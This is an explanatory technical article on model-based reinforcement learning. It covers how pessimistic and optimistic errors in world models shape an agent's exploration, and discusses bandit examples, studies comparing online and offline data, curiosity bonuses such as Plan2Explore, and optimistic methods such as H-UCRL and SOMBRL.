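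A developer with a failing robot can check for a search failure by scoring a demonstration. This takes one more pass through the model and no simulator, if the demonstration's last image serves as the goal. Computing the cost on real outcomes, which showed where Metaworld's scores went wrong, requires executing the plans, including the bad ones. That takes minutes in a simulator, but on a physical robot every comparison requires a real attempt.

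## How does a wrong model lead an agent to collect the wrong data?

A robot that learns online gets its training data from its own attempts, which it chooses using its model. If the model overrates a push, the robot tries it and records the actual result, so optimistic errors tend to be temporary. Pessimistic errors can be permanent, because the robot doesn't try pushes that the model underrates and so collects no data that contradicts it.

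### One choice, two errors

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows from long experience that option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 0.8, but the agent has never tried it and has only the model's estimate of its reward. Each time, the agent takes the option with the higher estimate.

If the model predicts a reward of 0.3 for B, the agent takes A and receives 0.5, as predicted. This gives it no reason to revise its estimate for B, so it keeps taking A. It earns 0.3 less per choice than it would from B, or 300 less over 1,000 choices.

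If the model predicts a reward of 1.3 for B, the error is just as large, but the agent tries B, receives 0.8 and corrects the estimate. B still looks better than A, so the agent keeps choosing it and loses nothing. If B's true reward were 0.2, the agent would lose 0.3 on the first try and go back to A. Overestimating B therefore leads to at most one bad choice, however long the agent keeps working.

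*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a similar example. One action pays 0.1 and the other pays 1, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both. It breaks the tie at random, so half the time it takes the worse action first. When it does, its estimate for that action rises above 0, and it never tries the better one.

Bad luck can turn an optimistic estimate into a pessimistic one. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. An agent that replaces its estimate with the average of the rewards it has received has a one in five chance of getting nothing on its first try, after which it never tries B again. It can reduce this risk by counting its initial estimate of 1.3 as an earlier reward. A failed first try then lowers the estimate only to 0.65, so the agent tries again. A second failure lowers it to 0.43, but two failures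 in a row happen only 4% of the time. *Context-Dependent Upper-Confidence Bounds for Directed Exploration* (2018) notes that agents that start out optimistic can still settle on a poor option if their optimism fades too quickly. They may also miss a later change in the world because they have stopped exploring by then.

Occasional random choices are the simplest protection. An agent that picks at random between A and B once in every 100 choices will try B about once in 200 choices, losing about 60 in the meantime. This works for a single choice but not for a long sequence. If the better outcome takes ten such unlikely actions in a row, the chance of reaching it in any one attempt is about $10^{-23}$.

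A world model with incorrect dynamics can also make a good option look bad. In the grid world of Wang and colleagues, a network trained on random moves had not learned that an agent picks up the key by reaching it, so every imagined route ended at a closed door. An agent collecting its own data with that model would have little reason to go to the key and would keep collecting data from the first room.

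### A model that is right about everything the agent does

The agent that always takes A never sees a wrong prediction. Control theorists studied this problem long before neural world models existed, and *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh et al., 2026) applies the control theorists' results to current systems. In the standard procedure, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, the agent fits the model that makes the recorded data most probable, follows the best policy under that model, and repeats with the new data.

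Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that this procedure finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. The example fails this condition, because a model with B at 0.3 and a model with B at 0.8 make the same prediction for A. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without the condition, the model's probabilities for what happens next are sure to become correct for the action that the agent's final policy takes in each state, but may be wrong for every other action.

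Let $p^\star$ be the true environment and $\pi^\star$ the best policy in it. Let $p_\infty$ and $\pi_\infty$ be the model and policy the agent settles on. The return of policy $\pi$ in environment $p$ is $J(p, \pi)$.

1. The agent's final policy is the best one under its final model, so the model puts the best achievable return at $J(p_\infty, \pi_\infty)$.
2. The model is right about everything this policy does, so $J(p_\infty, \pi_\infty) = J(p^\star, \pi_\infty)$.
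3. No policy can beat the best one, so $J(p^\star, \pi_\infty) \le J(p^\star, \pi^\star)$.

The final model can therefore underestimate the best achievable return but can't overestimate it. This result assumes that the agent observes the full state, which camera-based agents don't. Even so, a developer who checks the model against the agent's own recordings may find no error while the agent is missing a much better policy.

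An agent that always takes the option it currently estimates to be best sometimes escapes this trap. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the exact condition for repeated choices between options. The agent's average loss shrinks towards zero if, for every inferior option, knowing its true average payoff is enough to prove that it is inferior. For example, if the agent knows that the average payoffs of A and B add up to 1.3, learning that A's is 0.5 tells it that B's is 0.8. Otherwise there is a "decoy", another possible world in which an inferior option has the same average payoff but is the best one available. The agent can then get stuck choosing as if the decoy were the real world, though the probability of this may be low.

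A world model provides this kind of knowledge by generalizing. If a Push-T model has learned that the two halves of the crossbar mirror each other, recordings of pushes on the left also improve its predictions for pushes on the right. But generalization can spread a pessimistic error to pushes the robot has never tried.

### When a trial doesn't correct the model

Even an optimistic error lasts if the model is never trained on the result of the trial. This is normal in offline learning, where the robot can repeat the same failed push for as long as it runs. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured the effect of continued training in ScienceWorld, an environment in which the agent types commands and reads the replies. Two versions of the system started with the same model. One kept training it on new experience, and its model predicted 84–86% of the replies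 exactly throughout. The other kept the model fixed, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 68% because the policy had moved on to situations that the model's training hadn't covered. The comparison is based on three runs with the updated model and one with the fixed model.

A network can forget a correction as it trains on other data. Suppose the agent learns that an option with a reward of 0.2 is bad, but the network then trains on thousands of other choices until its estimate drifts back up to 1.3. The agent tries the option again and again gets 0.3 less than it could have. If the estimate for a good option drifts down to 0.3, the agent stops choosing it and gets no more data to raise the estimate.

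A model with too little capacity can learn the wrong value from a trial. Suppose the network can't distinguish option B, which gives a reward of 0.8, from a similar option C, which gives 0.1. After the agent tries each once, the model predicts the average, 0.45, for both. That is below the 0.5 from option A, so the agent abandons both. The model's initial overestimates have led to a lasting underestimate of B.

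An agent may also never reach the place where the model predicts a reward. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports a possible case in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. DreamerV3 trained there for 500,000 steps, and rewards were so rare that they averaged 0.03 in its recorded data. The average reward in the model's rollouts was 1.50, about 50 times as high, while the real return stayed below 0.05. If the result is right, the overestimate lasted because the robot never got far enough to test it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one family of mazes and the paper's summary is inconsistent. The heading "Hierarchy Amplifies" appears above a finding that a hierarchical agent had a gap 3.7 times smaller. The 14-fold improvement from the three proposed remedies was predicted by a model, not measured.

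### Retraining a model on its planner's failures

Robot world models often predict success for actions that fail, because their training data consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Trying those actions should correct the error. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton while the model's video showed a clean lift, and attributes the error to this imbalance in the training data.

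In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) found such errors in a planner called RP1 and tried to remove them. RP1 trains a small network to improve a plan step by step, using the predicted outcome and the direction in which each action should change. It needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. In the failed episodes on the block-moving task OGBench-Cube, the researchers found that LeWorldModel predicted the cube would stick to the gripper even after a missed grasp.

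A better search can't fix this, since the model rates the missed grasp as a success. Sommer and Schilling therefore changed the model.

1. They ran the trained planners in the simulator and recorded 3,600 episodes, half with the goal 25 steps away and half with the goal 100 steps away.
2. They mixed these recordings half and half with the original expert data.
3. They trained the world model on the mixture for one more pass, with a penalty for changing its image encoding.
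4. They retrained the planner inside the corrected model.

They did this for LeWorldModel and for PLDM, another latent model. An arm that did nothing succeeded in 56% of the episodes with nearby goals, so they also computed how much of the remaining 44 percentage points each planner gained.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Share of possible gain before | Share of possible gain after |
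|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

Failures fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with PLDM. Missed grasps that the model predicted as successes became much rarer with LeWorldModel, though PLDM had the larger gain in success. The researchers ran two rounds and reported the one that did better on separate validation tasks, the first for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM. They don't report a version given the extra training on only the old data, so some of the gain may come from longer training. They also say that retraining reduces this exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

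*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses a similar remedy. It plans with the model's gradients, corrects the resulting trajectories, and adds them to the training data, so the model learns about the unusual actions that this kind of planning produces.

Deliberately constructed failures may be more useful for training a world model than a planner's own failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) constructs them by altering the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts, then running the altered versions to see which still work. On 484 failures held back from training, models trained on the official data were wrongly optimistic 80% of the time. After training on the constructed failures, the rate fell to between 30% and 43%. With the same number of failures per task and the same amount of training, models trained on constructed failures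 scored successes 0.124 higher than failures on average, compared with 0.014 for models trained on fresh failures from a robot's own policy. A likely reason is that an altered demonstration closely resembles a success, so the model has to learn what makes the difference.

Sommer and Schilling's method also mainly corrects cases where the model predicts that a bad grasp will succeed, because a planner's recordings are full of grasps that the model rated highly. If the model wrongly predicts that a good grasp will miss, the planner won't attempt it, and the new data will contain little or nothing to correct that prediction.

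### Why pessimism protects a plan but stops exploration

The uncertainty penalties that protect offline agents from overrated actions also discourage exploration. Suppose again that action A is known to give a reward of 0.5, and that two networks trained on the same data predict rewards of 0.3 and 1.1 for action B. A pessimistic agent uses the lower estimate and takes A, while an optimistic agent uses the higher one and takes B. Whether pessimism is better depends on B's actual reward and on whether the agent can learn from trying it.

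| Agent | If B really pays 0.8 | If B really pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns online, optimistic | Finds B and keeps it | Loses 0.3 once |
| Learns online, pessimistic | Loses 0.3 every time | Loses nothing |
| Fixed data, optimistic | Loses nothing | Loses 0.3 every time |
| Fixed data, pessimistic | Loses 0.3 every time | Loses nothing |

With fixed data, optimism is often riskier than pessimism, although the two look equally risky in this table. A planner chooses among thousands of actions, and an action with few recordings and a very high estimate is often one that the model overrates. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) therefore subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, much as MOPO does, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty shrinks as the number of recordings of an action grows. The method's guarantee depends on how often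 the best action appears in the data, so a designer gives up the chance of finding something new in return for protection against unexpectedly bad results.

This is often a bad trade for an agent that can still learn. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call the result "pessimistic underexploration". They studied two model-free methods, SAC and TD3, which train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimation. The policy moves towards the action where this lower estimate is highest and then mostly chooses actions near it. If the peak is an error, the agent needs to try actions further away to find out, but by then it rarely does. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because it leads the agent to try the action and observe the outcome. The study includes evidence of pessimistic underexploration in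 a simulated four-legged robot.

Switching to the higher estimate would bring the overestimation back, so Ciosek and colleagues train the policy and value networks on a cautious estimate and choose actions in the environment using an optimistic one. Their method keeps those actions close to the trained policy. It learned a simulated humanoid task with less data than earlier methods.

Cautious planning can reduce exploration, but it is sometimes still worthwhile. Chang and colleagues' system collects its own data and scores rollouts by the lowest of ten value estimates, yet on their humanoid benchmark it learned better than the version without search.

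Too much caution can produce almost useless data. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a strong uncertainty penalty made walking robots stand still. If such a robot were learning online, it would mostly record itself standing. Hansen and Wang trained their model further on similar recordings, in which the agents of 20 tasks did nothing for 50 episodes each. On the 10 tasks that were new to the model, its rollouts improved from 12.5 dB worse than a repeated frame to 0.7 dB better, but the average planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.163. With recordings of random actions, the score was 0.228, and with recordings of experts or of people playing, it was 0.362. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the recordings that improved prediction did not always improve planning.

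### Do better predictors collect better data?

If pessimistic errors stop an agent from exploring, the model that predicts best on a given dataset may not collect the best data. In 2020, Babaeizadeh and colleagues made an early attempt to separate these two abilities. They compared their five model designs on seven image-based control tasks, including a running cheetah, a walking figure and an arm that reaches for a target. Every design chose its actions with CEM rather than a learned policy, so differences in their results should come from the models.

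In the online setting, each model collected its own 250,000 samples over 1,000 episodes, with random noise added to its plans. In the offline setting, the researchers pooled the recordings of all the models and trained each design from scratch on all 1.25 million samples. The maximum score on every task is 1,000. Each cell below gives the online score followed by the offline score. The last column gives the score of the same planner when it used the true simulator as its model.

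| Task | Reward only | Image rollout, reward from image | Image rollout, reward from latent state | Latent rollout, reward from latent state | Latent rollout, reward from image | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run | 102 / 217 | 447 / 503 | 240 / 490 | 426 / 502 | 233 / 282 | 671 |
| reacher_easy | 588 / 996 | 480 / 981 | 801 / 999 | 768 / 994 | 757 / 993 | 85 |
| cartpole_swingup | 215 / 258 | 381 / 685 | 398 / 406 | 341 / 413 | 261 / 281 | 394 |
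| cartpole_balance | 317 / 415 | 849 / 978 | 575 / 923 | 445 / 543 | 343 / 411 | 595 |
| finger_spin | 77 / 171 | 135 / 148 | 98 / 244 | 355 / 373 | 308 / 259 | 556 |
| ball_in_cup_catch | 205 / 985 | 43 / 910 | 204 / 949 | 711 / 996 | 421 / 932 | 957 |
| walker_walk | 156 / 300 | 373 / 568 | 251 / 731 | 645 / 552 | 541 / 383 | 926 |

The clearest reversal in ranking is on walker_walk. The design that rolls out images and predicts the reward from its latent state had the second-lowest score, 251, when trained on data it collected itself, but the highest, 731, on the shared data. PlaNet, the fully latent design, ranked first with 645 on its own data and third with 552 on the shared data. A developer who compared the models on a fixed dataset would have picked one that collects poor data.

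The true simulator scored 85 on reacher_easy, which shows that perfect prediction can also lead to poor plans. The planner looks only a short way ahead, and the arm gets a reward only at the target. When every plan it considers has a true reward of zero, a perfect model predicts the same reward for all of them, so the planner has no basis for choosing one. A flawed model may predict small differences between the plans, and these can be enough to get the arm moving. Sparse rewards don't fully explain the low score, though, because the simulator scored 957 on ball_in_cup_catch, where the reward is also sparse.

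### What the errors had to do with the scores

On the shared data, designs with a lower error in predicted reward tended to score higher. The correlation between error and score, which is negative when lower errors go with higher scores, was −0.98 on cheetah_run and between −0.47 and −0.62 on four other tasks. It was +0.86 on cartpole_balance, against the general pattern, and +0.58 on ball_in_cup_catch, though all the designs scored above 900 there. With only five designs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level, and only the cheetah_run result does.

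For the online setting, Babaeizadeh and colleagues shrank two of the designs to several sizes, which worsened their predictions by varying amounts. They compared each version's prediction error with its score.

| Task | Image rollout: image error | Image rollout: reward error | Latent rollout: image error | Latent rollout: reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run | −0.96 | −0.09 | −0.92 | 0.17 |
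| cartpole_swingup | −0.94 | −0.69 | −0.74 | 0.72 |
| cartpole_balance | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| walker_walk | −0.72 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.84 |
| reacher_easy | −0.36 | 0.63 | −0.88 | 0.25 |
| finger_spin | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| ball_in_cup_catch | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.75 |

Model versions that predicted images better tended to score higher on most tasks, but in 10 of the 14 cases, versions that predicted rewards worse tended to score higher. The researchers suggest that a model can fit the rewards it has seen so closely, and predict such low rewards elsewhere, that the planner keeps returning to familiar states.

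Good exploration could also cause high reward error, rather than result from it, if the researchers measured each model on the recordings its own agent collected. An agent that hardly ever finds a reward can predict zero every time and almost always be right, while a successful agent finds many different rewards, which are harder to predict.

They also tested optimism more directly by training the models only on low-reward states from cheetah_run, then measuring their reward predictions on trajectories that contained high rewards. The two designs that scored best on cheetah_run underestimated the rewards. Another design, which rolls out latent states and predicts the reward from an image, extrapolated well to the high rewards but performed poorly offline, which the researchers attributed to excessive optimism.

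This test gives little evidence that optimism helps exploration. On cheetah_run, the optimistic design scored 233 when it collected its own data, about half the scores of the two pessimistic designs (447 and 426). The optimistic design did unusually well online on walker_walk and finger_spin, but there was no comparable test of its optimism on those tasks.

### How much the 2020 study can support

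Most of the scores rose from the online to the offline setting, but the rise doesn't measure exploration, because the offline models had five times as much data and the two settings report different statistics. The online scores are averages, while each offline score is the 90th percentile of 100 test episodes, which ignores most of the failures. An agent that scores 950 in 15% of its episodes and 0 in the rest has an average of about 143 but a 90th percentile of 950. On ball_in_cup_catch, where the reward comes only once the ball is in the cup, the jump from 43 to 910 could come largely from this change of statistic.

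The change of statistic is less likely to explain the reversed rankings, because the researchers measured all the designs the same way within each setting. The amount of data is a more serious problem, because a larger network may gain more from extra data, and the designs that roll out images have about 8.4 million parameters while the latent ones have about 5.4 million. The rise from 251 to 731 may therefore come partly from better exploration by other models and partly from the larger amount of data. Training every design on a shared pool of 250,000 samples would have separated the two effects.

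Three scores fell in the offline setting, although it had both advantages. PlaNet went from 645 to 552 on walker_walk, and the design that combines latent rollouts with rewards from images fell on walker_walk and finger_spin. Neither the quantity of data nor the statistic easily explains these drops, so an agent may get something from its own data that a larger pool doesn't supply. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study used three runs per design and tuned its settings on a single task. The researchers describe their explanation in terms of optimism as speculation, and they warn that their results don't necessarily mean that less accurate models explore better.

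### Later tests

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the value of an agent's own data more carefully in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, comparing three DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks. The Active agent learned online for a million steps. The Passive agent had all of the Active agent's recordings from the start. The Tandem agent trained on the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random starting parameters.

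The Passive and Tandem agents usually did worse than the Active agent, even though they had the same data. In a maze where a dot has to reach the far corner, only the Active agent succeeded. The states on its final run had a median of 650 visits in the data. For the Passive and Tandem agents, the medians were 54.5 and 37, so they had entered states that the data barely covered.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. Each agent's policy learns to exploit the particular errors of its own model. When the Active agent acts on its model's errors, it records what actually happens, and those recordings correct the errors. A Tandem agent's model makes different errors, which the Active agent's recordings don't correct. In their next experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the Tandem agent the Active agent's exact world model at every stage of training. The Tandem agent's performance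 still dropped, slightly on some tasks and a lot on others, so the data had evidently suited the Active agent's policy as well as its model.

The Passive agent matched the Active agent when it collected a tenth of its data itself. Another version collected more data only when its model's error on its own episodes was at least 1.35 times the error on the recordings, and it needed to collect an average of 5.7% of its data. Training only on the later, more expert half of the recordings made performance worse, because good runs contain few of the mistakes an agent has to recover from.

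This agrees with the three falling scores in the 2020 study but not with the other 32, which rose. The results probably differ because Chen's Passive agents had recordings from one agent, while the 2020 models had recordings from five designs, which covered a wider range of states and may have included many that each model needed. Neither study shows whether a design with larger errors explores better, because Chen and colleagues tested only one design.

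Mete and colleagues tested optimism itself by building it into the model. They adapted a method from 1982 that adds a bonus for good news to the usual training objective:

$$\max_p\;\; \alpha \max_\pi J(p, \pi) \;+\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau} \log p(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_\tau, a_\tau)$$

The sum on the right favours models that fit the recordings, and the term on the left, with a small weight $\alpha$, favours models that predict a high return. In the example with two options, a model with B at 0.3 and one with B at 0.8 fit the recordings equally well if the agent has only ever taken A. The first predicts a best return of 0.5, from A, and the second predicts 0.8, from B, so even a tiny $\alpha$ selects the second model and the agent tries B. If B then returns 0.2, the second model's poorer fit to the recordings outweighs its bonus. For neural networks, Mete and colleagues approximate this with an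 extra loss that pushes the model's rollouts towards outcomes better than the critic's estimate.

With the optimistic loss, DreamerV3's average score on 26 Atari games rose from 97% to 153% after about two hours of play on each, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for almost all of this gain. Without them, the average would have risen by less than two percentage points. In Krull the median score fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs must have produced the higher average. The optimistic version had the higher average in 14 games and the lower in 11.

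The results are more convincing where rewards are rare, since an agent with a pessimistic model should have the most trouble there. In Private Eye, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 after 40 million samples. It matched DreamerV3's score in Montezuma's Revenge with fewer samples and did better on two control tasks with sparse rewards. Adding the loss to STORM, another world-model agent, raised its average score only from 76% to 81%. However, STORM with the loss scored about 6 points in Freeway, where STORM alone, DreamerV3 and the optimistic DreamerV3 all scored zero.

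The weight on optimism, $\alpha$, has to be small. Mete and colleagues set it to 0.0001, and at 0.1 the agent performed poorly on a task in which it swings up a pole. The theory behind the method also requires $\alpha$ to fade to zero as data accumulate, but more slowly than $1/t$, so that the agent doesn't stop exploring too early. Mete and colleagues kept $\alpha$ constant in their main experiments and suggest that the agent would explore better if $\alpha$ adapted to its experience.

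## Can an agent explore by seeking out its model's errors?

An agent can escape a pessimistic model by accident, when another error makes an untried action look good. It can also explore deliberately if it gets a bonus for going where its model is likely to be wrong, since the data it brings back should improve the model. Researchers call this bonus curiosity, or an intrinsic reward, and it can be added to the task's reward or replace it. The hard part is measuring how much the model can still learn from a visit.

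### A bonus for prediction error

The simplest bonus rewards the agent for the model's prediction error, which is the distance between the next image the model predicts and the one the agent sees after it acts. As the model learns about a place, the bonus there shrinks and the agent moves on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents trained only on such a bonus learned to play many Atari games, and two of them kept up rallies against each other in Pong.

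This bonus fails when the model can never learn to predict the next image. Suppose a screen in one room shows 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} = 7.07$ however long the model trains. Suppose the room next door is new, and its error starts at 20 and halves with each visit. An agent that always goes for the larger bonus visits the new room twice, for bonuses of 20 and 10. A third visit would bring only 5, less than the screen's 7.07, so the agent returns to the screen and stays there, even though a few more visits to the new room would have removed most of the remaining error.

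*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) ran almost this experiment in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each showed 200 random binary values, redrawn at every visit, and the other half were predictable. After 35,000 steps, an agent that sought prediction error had a model with an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Guessing 0.5 for 200 binary values gives an error of 7.07, so the error-seeking agent's model had apparently learned almost nothing about the predictable cells.

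Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The 2018 study put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. According to the study, the problem can also arise when the environment isn't random, because a poor learning algorithm, a network that is too small or a partly hidden state can make the next image just as unpredictable. In the version of Push-T with an off-centre mass, for example, a model that receives a single image would keep mispredicting how the block turns, and the agent would keep collecting a bonus for those errors.

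One remedy is to ignore the parts of the image that don't matter to the agent, such as leaves moving in a breeze, whose pixels a model can't predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives this example and proposes predicting only features of things that the agent can control or that can affect it. But according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails if the agent holds the remote control to a noisy TV, because its actions then influence the noise.

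Another remedy, dating from 1991, rewards the agent for the fall in the error instead of its size. In the example, successive visits to the new room would earn 10, 5 and 2.5, and the screen would earn nothing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this idea and describes the noisy-TV problem as a confusion of aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. The drawback is that the agent has to visit a place several times to find out whether the visits are worthwhile, because it can measure a fall in the error only after it happens.

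### Disagreement between models

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, replaced the prediction error with the disagreement between several models. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses PlaNet's latent model and trains five small networks alongside it. Each network takes the latent state $s$ and the action $a$ and predicts the encoder's features of the next image, which are 1,024 numbers. The bonus is the variance of the predictions:

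$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $K = 5$ is the number of networks, $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the five predictions. The predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and become more similar as the networks train on data from those situations.

The networks' predictions converge even on random noise, because the networks train on squared error and each one learns to predict the average outcome, which is the same for all five. Suppose that each network has trained on its own $n$ frames of the random screen and predicts their average. Each pixel of that average has a variance of $0.25/n$, so the disagreement over 200 pixels is about $50/n$, while the squared prediction error is about $50 + 50/n$.

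| Frames seen by each network | Squared prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 5 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 50.05 | 0.05 |

The disagreement bonus almost vanishes, while the prediction-error bonus never falls below 50.

Sekar and colleagues justify the formula by its link to information gain, the amount that an observation is expected to reveal about the right model. If $h$ stands for the features of the next image and $w$ for the unknown parameters of the right model, the information gain is

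$$I(h; w \mid s,a) = H(h \mid s,a) - H(h \mid w,s,a),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what comes next, and the second is what would remain if it knew the right model. Tossing a coin that is known to be fair has a total uncertainty of one bit, all of which would remain, so the toss reveals nothing. If the coin has either two heads or two tails and the agent doesn't know which, the total uncertainty is also one bit, but none of it would remain, so one toss reveals everything.

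Plan2Explore approximates this quantity. It assumes that every network's prediction has the same fixed amount of noise, which makes the second term constant. The first term grows as the networks' predictions move further apart, but it has no convenient formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of those predictions instead. The result measures only what the agent could learn about the average outcome. Suppose all five networks correctly predict that a block's average position after a push is where it started. The block might always stay put, or it might jump left or right with equal probability. The networks agree in both cases, so the agent gets no bonus for finding out which is true.

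### Planning towards expected surprise

A model-free agent gets its curiosity bonus only after it has reached a new state, when the state is no longer new. Plan2Explore can plan to reach states it has never visited because it calculates the disagreement inside imagined rollouts, which need no real images. It repeats the following steps.

1. Train the latent model and the five networks on all the recordings so far, starting with a few episodes of random actions.
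2. Train an exploration policy in imagination, with the disagreement at each predicted step as its only reward.
3. Run this policy in the real environment and add the recording to the data.

After exploration, the researchers supply a reward function. The agent uses it to label its old recordings, trains a reward head on them and learns the task in imagination, without further real experience.

They tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, using images of 64 by 64 pixels. It did better overall than random data collection and two earlier curiosity methods, and almost matched Dreamer, which had received the task's reward from the start. On a task with a hopping robot, it did better than Dreamer. They also took the data Dreamer had collected while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, and used it to train policies for running backwards and flipping in either direction.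 These policies did about as well as ones learned from random data, while Plan2Explore did well on all three tasks. Dreamer's data covered the part of the world that its own task led it to, so its model was of little use for other tasks.

The agent explored less effectively when it could plan only one step beyond its recorded states, which supports the case for planning ahead. The evidence about noise is weaker because the simulated tasks have little or no randomness in their dynamics. Each result also comes from only three training runs. A cheetah on an empty plane can do few different things, so an agent may be able to explore most of them in 1,000 episodes, which would be impossible in a kitchen.

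### Acting as if the best plausible model were true

Exploration without a reward can waste a lot of time when the task is already known. Another family of methods uses the uncertainty to be optimistic about the task. The agent keeps a set $\mathcal M_n$ of all the models that are consistent with its data after $n$ episodes. It then chooses the policy and the model together:

$$\pi_n, f_n = \arg\max_{\pi,\; f \in \mathcal M_n} J(f, \pi),$$

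where $J(f,\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if the dynamics are $f$. Suppose the goal is 12 centimetres away and the robot's data say that a push moves the block between 8 and 12 centimetres. The planner assumes 12.

A short argument shows why this leads to useful data. Let $f^\star$ be the real dynamics and $\pi^\star$ the best policy.

1. If $f^\star$ is in the set, the best return over the set can't be lower than the best real return, so $J(f_n, \pi_n) \ge J(f^\star, \pi^\star)$.
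2. The agent's real loss, $J(f^\star, \pi^\star) - J(f^\star, \pi_n)$, is therefore at most $J(f_n, \pi_n) - J(f^\star, \pi_n)$.
3. The second difference is the model's error about the policy that the agent is about to run. So if the agent loses a lot, it also records data that contradict the model it relied on.

An agent that simply trusts its best estimate has no such protection, because it can lose a lot of reward even when its model perfectly predicts the results of the actions it takes.

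Searching over a whole set of models is difficult. H-UCRL, the algorithm introduced in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020), turns the choice of model into extra actions. For every state and action, its model gives a mean prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each number in the next state. The planner then uses

$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1.$$

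The planner chooses the real action $a$ and also a number $\eta$ for each part of the state, as if it could steer the outcome to any point in the confidence interval. The constant $\beta$ sets the interval's width. The intervals need to be right only for one-step predictions, because the planner applies them again at each step.

But the planner then has to search over many more numbers. For simulated Push-T, with two numbers per action and five for the state, it would choose seven numbers per step instead of two. With DINO-WM's features, it would choose about 75,000. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a version that needs less computation. At each step of a rollout, it draws several plausible next states at random and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because it considers only the next reward, it can miss a state that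 leads to higher rewards later.

### SOMBRL and its guarantee

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid the extra search. Their agent plans with the mean prediction and adds the uncertainty to the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_n\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]$$

MOPO's formula for offline learning is almost the same, but it subtracts the uncertainty. Sukhija and colleagues prove that if $\lambda_n$ is large enough, then with high probability, for every policy, the total is at least the real return. The error in a policy's predicted return is at most proportional to the uncertainty along its rollout, so adding enough of that uncertainty makes the estimate optimistic. The three-step argument then applies again. The agent acts only on its best estimate when $\lambda_n$ is zero and explores without regard to the task when $\lambda_n$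 is very large.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total return lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy. With high probability, the regret grows no faster than

$$\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt N,$$

where $\Gamma_N$ measures how much an agent could learn from $N$ episodes at most. If $\Gamma_N$ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

The proof assumes bounded rewards, continuous dynamics, Gaussian noise and an agent that observes the full state. It also assumes that the real dynamics belong to a known family of functions and that the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly. If the model is a neural network instead, the guarantee holds only if the network's uncertainty estimates are right.

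Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be very weak. For one common family of smooth functions, $\Gamma_N$ grows like a power of $\ln N$, where the power is one more than the total number of state and action dimensions. For simulated Push-T, the power is 8, so the limit on regret grows like $(\ln N)^{12}\sqrt N$. If that rate held exactly, the limit on the average loss would start to fall only after $e^{24}$ episodes, about 26 billion. Like the simulation lemma, the guarantee is a worst-case result, and practical agents may learn much faster.

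Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to Dreamer, using a disagreement ensemble like Plan2Explore's, and trained on images. The optimistic version did about as well as Dreamer on most tasks. It did better on a finger-spinning task and on the Atari game Venture, where rewards are rare and Dreamer never found one. They then added a small penalty for large actions on two control tasks. Dreamer failed to solve either task, while the optimistic version earned much higher returns. This is the trap of pessimism again, since an agent that has never found the reward has learned only that large actions are penalized.

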